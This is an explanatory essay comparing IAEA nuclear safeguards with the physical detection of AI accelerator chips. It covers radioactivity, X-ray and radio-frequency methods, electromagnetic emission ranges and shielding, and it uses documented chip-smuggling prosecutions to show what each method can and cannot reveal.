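The IAEA wanted to sample a workshop in Tehran that belonged to the Kalaye Electric Company. Iran refused in March and allowed it in August, after renovating one of the buildings. The inspectors still found particles of both low-enriched and highly enriched uranium. In October Iran admitted that it had tested centrifuges there with uranium gas. According to the IAEA's November 2003 report, Iran said it had reached an enrichment of at most 1.2 per cent, which left the origin of the highly enriched particles unexplained.

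If Iran's explanation was true, imported parts should carry highly enriched particles, and parts made in Iran should carry few or none unless something had contaminated them. The particles should also match uranium from the country that supplied the parts. To check this, IAEA inspectors sampled all the major components, both imported and Iranian-made, along with manufacturing equipment.

The IAEA had taken about 300 samples by November 2004, when it reported that the Iranian-made parts had mostly low-enriched contamination, while the imported ones had both low- and high-enriched contamination. Many particles enriched to about 54 per cent were on imported parts and on rotors that Iran had assembled from them. Samples from the imported parts and the workshop contained practically no depleted uranium, which one would expect if Iran had enriched uranium there on any scale.

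Other results fitted Iran's account less well. Particles enriched to about 36 per cent were concentrated in one room of the workshop. Many samples contained extra uranium-236. Some samples from a possible country of origin did too, but at a different level. Information from the main supplier country also suggested that not all the highly enriched particles had come from there. The IAEA thought the evidence favoured Iran's account of much of the contamination, but did not rule out undeclared enrichment.

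The best test was to examine equipment from the supplier's side. In May 2005 another state gave the IAEA some centrifuge components, and by early August the agency's laboratory had analysed samples from them. The results supported the view that most of the highly enriched uranium came from abroad. In *Introductory Statement by Director General Mohamed ElBaradei to the Board of Governors*, ElBaradei credited Pakistan's cooperation with helping to answer the question. In early 2006 the IAEA (2006) was still investigating the source of the low-enriched particles and some of the highly enriched ones.

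Particles are very good evidence of what kind of material someone handled, but weaker evidence of where they handled it. Some of the particles enriched to 54 per cent were in filters at the Natanz plant before it had started operating. If the IAEA had treated every particle as proof of enrichment at the site where it was found, it would probably have accused Iran of producing highly enriched uranium that had arrived on second-hand machinery.

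### Swiping an empty server room

Environmental sampling works because nuclear material sheds particles that stay behind when it leaves, and the isotopes in those particles depend on what people have done to the material. None of this is true of AI chips.

Nuclear plants handle uranium and plutonium as gases, powders and solutions, and the Joint Research Centre starts from the principle that even a well-sealed process lets a little material out. An AI accelerator is a solid, packaged object that works by moving electrons around inside it. Fans and connectors wear, so a cloth wiped across a data-centre floor might pick up some copper, tin and plastic, but most other electronics contain these too. Isotopes wouldn't help distinguish accelerators from other electronics, because the silicon in an ordinary chip has essentially the same isotopic mix as the silicon in sand. A broken piece of an accelerator's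 die could reveal a lot under a microscope, but dies do not crumble in normal use.

This conclusion rests on how chips are made. No one appears to have published an experiment that tested a room for residue after the accelerators were removed. Such a test might find traces of coolant or heat-conducting paste, but other computers can use the same products.

If the owner removes the chips, the room contains nothing that only an AI chip could have left. The heat disperses and any radio emissions stop. In Tehran, inspectors could still recover particles from the workshop after Iran had moved the centrifuges out and rebuilt part of it. The owner of a secret data centre could hide its past use more completely just by removing the servers.

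A chip also lacks a clock like the one in plutonium. Running it does not change its isotopes, and it contains no useful counterpart to plutonium-241 that starts producing a new element when the chip leaves the factory. Its transistors slow slightly with use, but an inspector would need the chip to measure that, and would need the package to read any manufacturing date printed on it.

An inspector might still find signs of what an emptied data centre had held. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, suggests that operators could declare their ordinary processors, storage, network equipment and cooling systems along with their AI chips. If the owner removed only the AI chips, much of this other equipment could remain, and so could the racks and cabling. Heavy power cables and pipes for liquid cooling would suggest that the room had held densely packed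 computers. Software logs might list the missing chips by model and serial number.

This evidence is circumstantial, because the equipment could have served a scientific supercomputer, or the owner could have prepared the room and never installed the chips. Logs are more specific, but an owner who controls the computers can delete or rewrite them.

Circumstantial evidence can still be useful. In 2003 the IAEA's experts concluded from the centrifuges at Natanz that Iran could not have developed them without testing them with uranium gas. Iran denied any such testing until October. But the IAEA also had the particles from the workshop, evidence that did not depend on its experts' judgement or on Iran's records. If the owner of an empty server room said that it had once held a computer for weather forecasting, an inspector might doubt him but could not prove him wrong by taking swipe samples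 from the floor.

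## What an unpowered chip gives away

The chips missing from an emptied server room are probably in boxes, either in storage or on their way to a buyer. Without power they give off no heat or radio noise, so an inspector can only examine their materials, using passive or active detection.

### The radioactivity of a chip package

Every chip is very slightly radioactive. Solder, the metal that joins the die to its package, contains traces of uranium, thorium and the elements they decay into, and some of these release alpha particles. An alpha particle travels only about 25 micrometres through silicon, but it knocks loose more than a million electrons on the way. If enough of these electrons collect in one memory cell, they can turn a stored 1 into a 0. Engineers call this a soft error because the cell still works afterwards.

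Chipmakers buy purified solder to avoid these errors. Honeywell, an American supplier, grades it by how many alpha particles a detector counts per square centimetre of surface per hour. The limit is 0.01 for the low-alpha grade, 0.002 for the ultra-low grade and 0.001 for the purest. Technic, another supplier, says ordinary industrial lead typically gives between 10 and 100.

An accelerator's package is five or six centimetres on a side and contains several layers of solder joints. A generous estimate of their total surface is 100 square centimetres. At the limit for the ultra-low grade, this solder would emit 100 × 0.002 = 0.2 alpha particles an hour, or one every five hours. A kilogram of weapon-grade plutonium emits about 200 million neutrons an hour, a billion times as many. The ratio understates the difference in escaping radiation, because nearly all the chip's alpha particles stop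 inside the package.

The glass fibre in a circuit board also contains natural traces of uranium and thorium, so a whole server emits more radiation than the solder alone. But the concrete floor under the crate contains them too, and the potassium in the body of the porter who carries it emits several hundred gamma rays a second, which a radiation detector would pick up more easily than the server's emissions.

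Chips are also likely to become less radioactive. A supplier's article in Semiconductor Packaging News describes growing demand for the purest solders as manufacturers stack dies and pack connections more tightly, both of which they do to build accelerators. Chipmakers therefore already purify their product for reasons unrelated to inspection, whereas removing a warhead's plutonium-240 to hide the weapon would be an expensive extra step.

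### X-ray images

Active detection works better. Customs officers already use X-ray scanners at ports, which send a beam of several million electronvolts through a container and record what reaches the detectors on the far side. The range is a few metres at most, as in the radiography of warheads. Metal packaging offers little protection, since the strongest scanners can penetrate about 30 centimetres of steel and a server's case is a millimetre or two thick.

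The die is almost invisible in such an image. A layer of thickness *x* lets through a fraction e^(−μ*x*) of the beam, where μ depends on the material and the X-ray energy. At around two million electronvolts, μ is about 0.1 per centimetre for silicon and nearly 0.4 for copper. A die less than a millimetre thick therefore absorbs about 1 per cent of the beam, while each centimetre of copper in the heat sink absorbs about 30 per cent. The scanner mainly shows heat sinks, power supplies and the metal frame.

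A scan can show that a crate contains electronics, and perhaps what kind. Many AI servers contain a board with eight large heat sinks in two rows, which looks very different from a crate of laptops. Software can already pick out guns in luggage scans, so it could perhaps learn to recognise this arrangement too. No one appears to have published a test of this on accelerators, with either cargo or luggage scanners. The experiment would be quite cheap, but a fair test would have to include other servers with large heat sinks, and crates with the boards packed at odd angles or behind other metal.

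X-ray images are much sharper when the chip is out of its server. Electronics companies use X-ray microscopes to check solder joints and to spot counterfeit components by comparing them with genuine ones. These images would show an accelerator's large processor die with stacks of memory beside it. Gaming cards usually have their memory outside the package, so an inspector could tell them from accelerators. But some network and scientific processors have the same layout as accelerators.

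Even a perfect image might not show which legal category a chip belongs to. After American rules cut off sales of the H100 to China in 2022, Nvidia offered Chinese buyers the H800, which had slower connections to other chips but used the same die design. Until the government tightened the rules in late 2023, a company needed a licence to sell the H100 to China but not the H800, though an X-ray would probably have shown no difference between them.

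### Radio waves, dogs and elements

People who search rooms for hidden microphones use a non-linear junction detector, which can find electronics that are switched off. It sends out a radio wave and listens for a reply at a multiple of the original frequency. The reply comes from semiconductor junctions, the boundaries inside transistors and diodes where current flows more easily one way than the other. For a small voltage *v*, the current through a junction is roughly

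*i* = *a*₁*v* + *a*₂*v*²

If the incoming wave makes *v* equal to *V* cos ω*t*, the squared term becomes ½*a*₂*V*²(1 + cos 2ω*t*). The junction therefore sends back a weak wave at twice the incoming frequency. In ordinary metal *a*₂ is practically zero, so a steel beam reflects only the original frequency. Corroded metal joints can cause false alarms, but they tend to return a stronger signal at three times the incoming frequency than at twice, which helps an operator recognise them.

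The strength of the received reply falls with the sixth power of distance. The power that reaches the chip falls with the square of the distance, the power of the reply is proportional to the square of the power that reaches the chip, and the reply weakens with the square of the distance again on its way back. Doubling the distance therefore cuts the received signal to a sixty-fourth, compared with a sixteenth for neutron interrogation. Because the reply grows with the square of the transmitted power, doubling the range takes a transmitter eight times as powerful. Hand-held detectors usually work within a metre or two.

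A sealed metal box blocks the method's signal completely, and the metal-coated bags that protect chips from static electricity weaken it. Even without shielding, the operator learns only that a semiconductor is present, which is also true of a musical greetings card.

Dogs can also find electronics that are switched off. In the early 2010s, a chemist at Connecticut's forensic laboratory identified a compound, triphenylphosphine oxide, that many memory devices give off, and police began training dogs to find it. In 2015 one of these dogs, a Labrador called Bear, found a USB stick that officers had missed in a house in Indiana. The dog has to come close enough to smell the device, and a sealed metal case can keep the scent in. This method is useful in a home, where a hidden memory stick may be the only electronics in a cupboard. In an electronics warehouse, the dog would pick up scents from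 every shelf, and nothing suggests that accelerators smell different from other circuit boards.

Elemental analysis comes closest to what nuclear inspectors do. In X-ray fluorescence, an instrument fires X-rays that knock inner electrons out of atoms. Other electrons drop into the gaps and release X-rays with energies that identify the element. Scrap dealers sort metals this way with a hand-held device, but it nearly has to touch the object and analyzes only a thin surface layer. If an inspector held one against a steel crate, it would identify the steel but not the chips inside.

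Neutrons go deeper, and a nucleus that absorbs one emits gamma rays at energies characteristic of the element. Many of these gamma rays pass through a steel case, though the steel adds its own. The equipment usually has to be within about a metre of the object. It would mostly detect copper, aluminium, iron, silicon and tin in a crate of AI accelerators, and much the same in a crate of power supplies.

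Advanced transistors contain a rarer element, hafnium, in an insulating layer a few nanometres thick. A 2-nanometre layer of hafnium oxide covering an entire eight-square-centimetre die would weigh less than 20 micrograms. Detecting so little inside a server would be extremely hard, and ordinary phone processors also contain hafnium.

Plutonium is an element, so an instrument that identifies its atoms identifies the material. An accelerator contains the same kinds of atoms as other advanced chips and differs only in how they are arranged. An inspector has to see that arrangement or read a label to tell what kind of chip it is. Neither method will normally distinguish one chip from others of the same model. A serial number would, but anyone can change it with a new sticker.

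These tools can still catch some false declarations. If a smuggler declares a crate as furniture, an X-ray image of circuit boards gives the customs officer a reason to open it. The tools are much less likely to expose a smuggler who declares some other kind of electronics, as American prosecutors say one group did.

### The "adapters" in New Jersey

The best-documented American case is Operation Gatekeeper, an investigation into exports of H100s and the newer H200s. Alan Hao Hsu, a Texan businessman, and his company pleaded guilty in October 2025. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of these chips in about eight months. They falsified the shipping papers to hide the contents and recipients. Hsu and his company received more than $50 million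 by wire transfer from China.

The department has also charged two other men, Benlin Yuan and Fanyue Gong. Both pleaded not guilty, according to The Wire China, so the following account is an allegation. It comes from *Criminal Complaint* (Fox, 2025), a Commerce Department agent's sworn statement in the case against Yuan.

On 10 May 2025, a representative of a logistics company told agents about 14 pallets in its New Jersey warehouse and 26 more on the way. The representative had seen the contents of at least one earlier shipment and had photographs of boards marked "Nvidia". The orders for these shipments typically gave only the number of pallets, their weight and their dimensions.

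Two days later, an undercover agent who spoke Mandarin visited the warehouse. He watched two men cover the Nvidia labels with new ones for "SANDKYAN", apparently an invented brand, and one of them told him the relabelling was for "export purposes". By the next day the boxes had labels reading "Adapter Group", along with new serial numbers and QR codes. Since March, a New York shipping company had been filing export declarations for "adapters" bound for an air freight facility near Toronto's airport. The company stated in the filings that no licence was necessary and left the export classification field blank.

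An X-ray scan could have shown that these boxes contained circuit boards, and a junction detector held against an unshielded board could have found semiconductors, but both results would have been consistent with the word "adapters".

Agents took the goods, and the buyers thought the undercover agent had stolen them. Fox alleges that the buyers offered him $1 million to return the goods but insisted on inspecting them first. Six men came to open every box, carrying an inventory and photographs of the boards with both the Nvidia labels and the false ones. Even the buyers, who presumably knew their shipment better than any customs officer could, had to open the boxes to check it.

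The government valued the equipment at about $30.3 million. It included 91 boards that each held eight H200s, and 23 Nvidia boards whose part and model the agents listed as unknown. The agents had these boards in their possession but could not state the model because the labels had been changed. A technician could probably have identified them by taking off the heat sinks or switching them on.

### Dummy servers and a packing list

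A larger case involves servers from an American manufacturer widely believed to be Super Micro. Prosecutors allege that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of them in 2024 and 2025, using false records that named it as the final user. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, servers went from the United States to Taiwan and then to the company, before a logistics firm repacked them in unmarked boxes for China. At least $510 million worth allegedly went to China in a few weeks of spring 2025.

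When the manufacturer's compliance staff wanted to see the servers that were supposed to be in storage, the conspirators showed them thousands of non-working replicas, according to the indictment. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) reports that the staff recorded 2,107 servers in August 2025. Before a later Commerce Department inspection, surveillance cameras recorded two men using a hair dryer to loosen labels and serial-number stickers so they could move them onto the replicas.

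It is unclear how good the replicas were. EconoTimes also mentions an allegation that one auditor was away, staying with a buyer, so the inspection may not have been thorough. An X-ray or a junction detector would have exposed a replica that was only a metal case, but a replica with cheap circuit boards inside would still pass a junction detector test. Trying to run the servers would have exposed any that didn't work. These tests may therefore be more useful for checking that a declared server is real than for finding a hidden one.

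Ting-Wei Sun, a broker and one of the three men charged, pleaded guilty in late 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to smuggle goods and conspiracy to obstruct justice, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. His plea establishes his guilt, but it doesn't prove every detail of the indictment or anything about the other two men. Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of Super Micro, has pleaded not guilty, and Ruei-Tsang Chang remains at large. Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro.

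In October 2026 federal agents arrested Greg Lui, who owns a computer company near Los Angeles. The U.S. Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) announced the charges, which no court has yet tested. Prosecutors say he told manufacturers that his customers were in Malaysia, Singapore and similar places, where shipments needed no export licence at the time, and then had freight companies send the servers on to China. The Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026) describes one order in the indictment, for 27 servers with H100 chips, priced at about $7.6 million. A packing list gave their destination as Kuala Lumpur, but soon afterwards one of Lui's alleged partners emailed a Malaysian official that all 27 had gone to China.

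In this last case the documents apparently described the hardware correctly but gave a false destination. A perfect chip detector at the port of Los Angeles would have confirmed that the crates held H100 servers, as the papers stated, so officers would have had no reason to stop them.

### How far the cases can be trusted as evidence

Only the New Jersey complaint gives much detail about how investigators found the goods, and they found them because someone in the warehouse talked. The evidence against Lui includes bank records and emails. The Justice Department's announcement of the Super Micro charges leaves out how that investigation began. None of the three accounts describes a scanner, a dog or a radio detector finding the chips. American officials have reportedly hidden location trackers in some shipments, but they do this to follow crates they already suspect.

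This doesn't prove that instruments would have failed, because customs officers may not have scanned these crates, and investigators have good reasons not to publish everything that helped them. All three schemes also depended on buying from American suppliers, so they left orders, payments and messages that American investigators could obtain. A government moving chips between its own warehouses would leave fewer records.

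The cases are also a biased sample because the authorities only know about the smugglers they noticed. The New Jersey group hired an outside warehouse, relabelled the goods in front of a stranger and told him why. A more careful group might use its own building and staff, and there would be no court documents about it.

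## What a running chip radiates

A running chip gives off radio waves, a magnetic field, heat and often some noise. An observer can record all of these passively, but only while the power is on.

### Why switching currents radiate

A steady current produces a steady magnetic field around its wire and emits no radio waves. If the current changes, the magnetic field changes with it, and a changing magnetic field produces an electric field. That electric field also changes, which produces a magnetic field in turn, and some of the energy travels away from the wire as a wave. A radio station does this deliberately by driving an oscillating current through an antenna. In a processor, billions of transistors draw current in short pulses as they switch on and off, so the wires that feed and connect them act as weak antennas.

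Much of this switching is irregular and spreads its energy thinly over many frequencies, where it is hard to tell from noise. Regular signals are easier to pick out because they concentrate their energy at a few frequencies. The most regular signal in a computer is the clock, a voltage that rises and falls at a fixed rate to keep the circuits in step. A clock also radiates at multiples of its own frequency. *A Survey of Electromagnetic Side-Channel Attacks* (Sayakkara, Le-Khac and Scanlon, 2019) demonstrates this with an Arduino, a small circuit board whose clock runs at 16 megahertz (million cycles a second). A cheap radio receiver nearby picked up the clock at twice that frequency, 32 megahertz.

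Voltage regulators also radiate strongly. An accelerator's transistors need a very large current at about one volt, but the power supply delivers 12 volts or more. Regulators on the circuit board lower the voltage by switching the current on and off, typically hundreds of thousands of times a second. *Application Agnostic EM Side-Channel Emanations of the FPGA Clock Distribution Network* (2026), which studies chips whose circuits the user can reconfigure, names clocks and switching regulators as the main high-frequency emitters. *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (Wang and Oswald, 2024) points out that GPUs tend to give off more observable signals than ordinary processors because they use more power and move more data.

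In *Graphics Peeping Unit*, Zhan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found that a graphics card's memory clock was very noticeable in the radio spectrum, but they could hardly find the processor's own clock. They tested six consumer cards from AMD and Nvidia, released between 2016 and 2021, by changing each card's clock speeds and looking for a matching change in the spectrum.

Wire length probably explains part of the difference. A wire radiates best when it is a sizeable fraction of a wavelength long, and at 2,000 megahertz the wavelength is 15 centimetres. On these cards the memory chips are on the circuit board a few centimetres from the processor, so the wires between them are about the right length for an antenna. An accelerator's memory is inside the package, millimetres from the processor, so its wires should radiate less. However, an accelerator's regulators carry more current than a gaming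 card's.

### How the emissions weaken with distance

Close to a wire, most of the energy in the fields moves into the surrounding space as the current rises and returns as the current falls. Engineers call this region the near field. For a small loop of current, the magnetic field there falls with the cube of distance, so at twice the distance it is an eighth as strong. Further out, in the far field, energy travels away as waves and does not return. The waves spread out as neutrons do, so the power that reaches each square metre falls with the square of distance.

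For a small source, the near field gives way to the far field at roughly the wavelength divided by 2π. At 2,000 megahertz this is a little over 2 centimetres, so an antenna across the room is in the far field. The current in a card's power cable varies much more slowly, about a thousand times a second for some programs. A wave of that frequency would be 300 kilometres long, so its near field would extend for nearly 50 kilometres. Anyone trying to measure this current from outside is therefore measuring a field that hardly radiates and fades quickly with distance.

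### Measured ranges

To find out how far the memory clock's signal carries, Zhan and colleagues put each card in a desktop computer and moved a directional antenna around it. They counted a signal as detected if, after processing, it was at least 7 decibels above the noise, or about five times the noise's power. When the computer case had a translucent side panel, they detected all six cards from more than 3 metres away in almost every direction. They detected many of them at 6 metres, which was as far as the office allowed, so the true range may be longer. An all-metal case weakened the signal on some sides, but they could still detect it from 3 metres or more in many other directions.

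Ordinary walls weakened the signal but did not block it. A plaster wall 15 centimetres thick reduced it by at most 1.3 decibels, or about a quarter of its power. A concrete wall of the same thickness reduced it by up to 8.6 decibels, which leaves about a seventh of the power. Because power falls with the square of distance, that loss would shorten the range to a little over a third, so a card detectable at 6 metres in the open would still be detectable at about 2 metres through the concrete.

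These distances are similar to the roughly 15 metres at which a hand-held neutron detector could find a plutonium warhead. But a card's emissions are much easier to block than a warhead's neutrons, and they reveal less about their source.

A newer study, *Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026), reports shorter distances because it tested for something harder to detect than a running chip. It examined whether the numbers inside a small language model affected the radio signal from the Nvidia RTX 4090, a high-end gaming card, that was running it. The antenna was 25 centimetres from the processor with nothing in between, and then 100 centimetres away behind a sheet of glass. The numbers affected the signal at both distances, but showing this at 100 centimetres took two million recordings. Detecting that the card is on takes far less data, so 100 centimetres is not the limit for detecting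 its presence.

Horvath and colleagues also found that the memory emits a much stronger signal than the processor clock, which agrees with the 2022 measurements. They chose the clock's weaker signal because it was more likely to carry the details they wanted.

They describe their measurements as far-field, which is open to some doubt. For a source that is not small compared with the wavelength, a common formula puts the boundary at

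*R* = 2*D*² / λ

where *D* is the source's largest dimension and λ is the wavelength. They used the die, which is 2.5 centimetres across, and a wavelength of 12 centimetres, which puts the boundary at about 1 centimetre. But they acknowledge that something other than the die may be radiating. If the whole card does, and is 30 centimetres long, the boundary moves out to 1.5 metres, and both antenna positions were inside it. The measurements are still valid, but anyone who wants to extrapolate from them to longer distances should not assume that the signal falls off as it would in the far field.

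### Cards driven as transmitters

The longest-range signals come from cards that researchers deliberately used to send messages. *Turning GPU into an FM Radio* (Xiao, Feng and Han, 2026) describes MagWhisper, a system built to show that a computer with no network connection could still leak data. Its program varied the current in a graphics card to encode a message, and a magnetic sensor outside the case, costing about $3, picked up the message.

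A long straight wire carrying a current *I* produces a magnetic field at distance *r* of

*B* = μ₀*I* / 2π*r*

where μ₀ is a constant of nature. A card that draws 360 watts at 12 volts needs 30 amperes, which gives 60 microtesla at 10 centimetres, slightly more than the Earth's magnetic field. A real cable also contains return wires, which carry the same current the other way and cancel most of the field. If the two sets of wires are 5 millimetres apart, only about 3 microtesla remain at 10 centimetres. This is closer to the published traces, which show a few microtesla at most. It also means that the field should fall with the square of distance or faster, although Xiao and colleagues describe a simple inverse relationship.

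The sensor received messages from up to 35 centimetres away, though at that distance about one bit in eighteen was wrong. Even with the card idle, interference 30 centimetres from the computer reached 4 microtesla. The system also worked through a 25-centimetre concrete wall. It worked from inside a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio waves, because thin metal does little to block a field that changes so slowly.

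The same program also changed the memory's radio emission. With a directional antenna tuned to 5,500 megahertz, the researchers received the message from 14 metres away, provided the computer was unshielded. This is more than twice the distance in the 2022 experiment, but the two are not comparable, because the 14-metre receiver was set up to detect a kind of pattern that the researchers had designed to stand out. The owner of a hidden data centre would have no reason to run such a program. An inspector might ask the owner of a declared card to run one, but the pattern would then be an engineered signature.

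A running chip produces a magnetic field without special software. In *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?*, Maia, Xiao and colleagues studied the magnetic emissions of GPUs that were simply running neural networks.

These experiments all used consumer cards, though Horvath and colleagues also put a probe directly over a small embedded GPU. None tested a data-centre accelerator such as the H100. An inspector would need results from the same experiment on a server with eight accelerators, first with the lid off and then closed in its rack. Until someone publishes those results, the 6-metre figure applies only to gaming cards in desktop computers.

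### Sound and heat

A chip has no moving parts, but coils and capacitors in the voltage regulators around it can vibrate, making a hum or whine as the current through them changes. Sayakkara and colleagues describe research that used these sounds to distinguish between a processor's operations. In a data centre, the server fans are far louder. A fan's noise depends on its blades and speed, so a storage server sounds much like an AI server with the same fans. A liquid-cooled server may have few fans or none.

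An H100 can draw 700 watts and gives off about as much heat as a small electric heater. Warm objects radiate infrared light, but its spectrum depends on the object's temperature and surface, so a heat sink at 60 degrees looks the same whatever chip is underneath. Heat has nothing like the gamma-ray lines that identify uranium-235. Most of the heat reaches the outside in the air or water that cools the server, mixed with heat from everything else in the room.

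The ranges researchers report for sound and heat come from computers programmed to send messages with them. Xiao and colleagues list 1 metre for a system that varied its fan noise and 40 centimetres for one that varied its temperature. A chip not programmed to signal would presumably be harder to recognise.

### Emission limits and shielding

Regulators already require manufacturers to suppress the radio signal, because a computer that radiates too strongly interferes with nearby radios. The rules limit the energy a device may emit at any frequency above 30 megahertz, and according to Zhan and colleagues, many clock signals are strong enough to exceed the limits.

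A rough calculation shows how little the rules allow. Suppose the limit is a field of 500 microvolts per metre at a distance of 3 metres, which is about what the United States applies to household equipment at these frequencies. For a source that radiates equally in all directions, the power is

*P* = *E*²*r*² / 30

with *E* in volts per metre. This gives 75 billionths of a watt in each megahertz of spectrum. A mobile phone can transmit at about 0.2 watts, over two million times as much, so a guard's phone in the car park would be a much stronger source than any one card in the building. Limits for commercial equipment are somewhat looser. In both cases the purpose is to keep a device from disturbing a receiver a few metres away, so the rules directly reduce the range at which anyone could detect a chip.

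Designers often comply by using spread-spectrum clocking, which sweeps the clock's frequency back and forth over a small range about 30,000 times a second. The total energy stays the same, but less of it falls at any single frequency. On the cards in the 2022 study, this turned one strong line into more than 120 weak ones, spread over at least 4 megahertz.

The weak lines are evenly spaced, so an observer can recover the signal by adding them up. Zhan and colleagues added the energy at 120 evenly spaced frequencies, which makes the signal 120 times larger while random fluctuations in the noise grow only about 11 times (the square root of 120). A technique that helps a card pass its emission test therefore also gives it a more recognisable pattern, though only for someone who knows to look for it.

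Metal shielding is more effective. Horvath and colleagues expect it to stop the far-field emissions completely. Most servers already sit in a metal case inside a metal rack, although vents and cables let some of the signal out. When Zhan and colleagues reported their findings to the manufacturers, Nvidia replied that it was continually looking for ways to reduce emissions from its boards, and AMD said it had found no effective fix.

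Governments have a further reason to shield their computers, which is that these emissions can reveal secrets. Intelligence agencies have known this for decades and have their own standards for suppressing the emissions. A state that wanted to hide a data centre would probably already employ people who know how to build a shielded room. Radio waves are much easier to shield than a warhead's neutrons, because a thin layer of metal without gaps stops them. Low-frequency magnetic fields get through thin metal, but the sensor in the MagWhisper experiments had to be within arm's length to detect them.

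### What the emission identifies

Detecting a memory clock shows that some device with that kind of memory is running, but identifying the model requires more information. Each card in the 2022 study switches between several memory speeds as its workload changes, and the speeds vary from card to card.

| Card | Memory clock frequencies (megahertz) |
|---|---|
| AMD RX 580 | 600; 2,000; 4,000 |
| AMD RX 5600 XT | 400; 2,000; 2,500; 3,500 |
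| AMD RX 5700 XT | 400; 2,000; 2,500; 3,500 |
| Nvidia GTX 1080 | 405; 810; 4,513; 5,005 |
| Nvidia GTX 1650 | 405; 810; 4,001 |
| Nvidia RTX 3060 | 405; 810; 5,001; 7,301; 7,501 |

An observer who waits for a card to go through its speeds can narrow down the possibilities. Among these six cards, a signal at 4,513 megahertz would point to the GTX 1080. But two of the AMD cards have the same set of speeds, and all three Nvidia cards share their two lowest speeds. A longer list of devices would contain more overlaps. The 810-megahertz signal is also next to a band that North American television has used, so other transmissions can drown it out.

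The owner also has some control over the frequencies, whereas nobody can change the energy of uranium-235's 186 keV line. Zhan and colleagues note that a user can switch off the automatic changes and set fixed clock speeds. An owner could do this to remove some of the clues, or possibly to make one card look like another.

When Xiao and colleagues ran the same code on several cards, the magnetic field of a GTX 1080 Ti varied 550 times a second and that of an RTX 2070 varied 1,300 times. This difference would help an observer identify a card's model only if they knew what code it was running, because other code produces other frequencies.

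Two cards of the same model can differ in their emissions because small manufacturing differences make their clocks run at slightly different rates. When Zhan and colleagues recorded two similar cards at once, they could sometimes see two slightly offset sets of lines, which would be useful for counting a few cards. Recognising one of the cards six months later is harder because clocks drift with age and temperature, and the researchers did not test whether they could do this.

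Other researchers have tried to recognise individual devices. *To See or Not to See* (2025), a survey of methods for fingerprinting devices, reports that processors, memory and other integrated circuits have electromagnetic emissions unique to each device. *MAGNETO* (2020) fingerprints USB flash drives by their unintended magnetic emissions. Sayakkara and colleagues also cite work in which counterfeit hardware had a different emission pattern from the genuine product, even though the counterfeiters had tried to copy the design.

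One method in that survey, called RF-DNA, divides a recorded signal into equal stretches. It calculates four statistics each for amplitude, phase and frequency, both for every stretch and for the whole signal. With ten stretches this gives 11 × 4 × 3 = 132 numbers, which serve as the device's fingerprint. Sayakkara and colleagues report that one group found the method reliable for the unintended emissions of computing devices, while another, working with small microcontrollers, thought it needed more study.

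These methods have a very short range. Many of the methods in *To See or Not to See* require a probe in the near field, and an early experiment that told processors apart used a loop antenna 3 millimetres wide, inside a Faraday cage to keep out other signals. The methods also need an earlier measurement of the same device, taken under trusted conditions, for comparison. The emissions depend on what the device is doing as well as on its hardware, so software complicates the comparison. (Inspectors can also fingerprint a chip without an antenna by running test code on it.) None of these studies appears to have tried to recognise an individual data-centre accelerator by its emissions.

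### Ten thousand chips in a building

A large data centre contains thousands of chips, and together they should be detectable from further away than one. Suppose that each of *N* chips radiates a power *P* equally in all directions. Their clocks are independent, so the waves drift in and out of step, and on average their powers simply add up. At a distance *r*, the power reaching each square metre is *NP*/4π*r*². If an observer can just detect one chip at a distance *r*₁, the observer can detect *N* of them where this equals *P*/4π*r*₁², which gives

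*r* = *r*₁√*N*

With *r*₁ = 6 metres and *N* = 10,000, the range is 6 × 100 = 600 metres. At that distance an observer could sit in a van on a public road.

The building reduces this range. A loss of *L* decibels divides the power by 10^(*L*/10) and the range by the square root of that, 10^(*L*/20). If the server cases, racks and walls together weaken the signal by 40 decibels, the range falls by a factor of 100, back to 6 metres. The 40 decibels is an assumption, equal to the loss through between four and five of the concrete walls in the 2022 experiment. A properly shielded room can weaken the signal by 100 decibels, which would reduce the range from 600 metres to 6 millimetres.

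The calculation also assumes that an accelerator radiates as strongly as a gaming card in a desktop computer, that 6 metres is the limit for one card, and that the background is no worse outside the data centre than in the office where the researchers measured it. Any of these assumptions could be wrong by a large factor. The calculation also treats all the chips as being at a single point, which is reasonable at 600 metres but not at 6, where an observer outside the wall would be close to some racks and far from others.

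The researchers got their range partly by adding up the evenly spaced lines that a spread-spectrum clock produces, about 30 kilohertz (thousand cycles a second) apart. This would not work on thousands of cards whose clocks differ slightly. A difference of 50 parts in a million, which would be ordinary for cheap components, could offset two cards at 2,000 megahertz by 100 kilohertz. The cards' lines would then fill the gaps between one another, leaving only a smooth rise in the noise. The observer would have to detect that rise without adding up lines, so the range would be less than 600 metres even in free space.

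If the observer in the van did detect a rise at the right frequencies, it would be some evidence that the building contains a lot of electronics with memory clocks in that range. It would be very weak evidence that they are AI chips, because a data centre full of ordinary servers could raise the noise in much the same way. The observer also couldn't tell one chip from another, because the blurring removes the small offsets between their clocks. A building that size has other signs that are much harder to hide, such as its electricity supply and the heat it gives off.

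### A monitor fixed beside the chip

If the owner cooperates, an inspector can avoid the problem of range by leaving a sensor next to the equipment. *AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt, 2021) proposes this for military drones and similar machines, and calls the device a Van Eck radiation sensor, after a common name for the emissions of unshielded electronics. Inspectors would confirm that the machine complied with the agreement, then attach the sensor and record the patterns the machine gives off when it runs its approved software. If the sensor later picked up an unfamiliar pattern, it would alert the inspectors, who could return to examine the machine.

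Mittelsteadt wants to detect changes in software, but a similar device might detect changes in hardware. A monitor inside a server could show that an accelerator had stopped running or that someone had replaced it with another model. It might even reveal a swap for another chip of the same model, if close-range fingerprinting works on accelerators. It would then serve much the same purpose as the seals and cameras in nuclear safeguards. It could not help find undeclared chips, because nobody would have attached a monitor to them.

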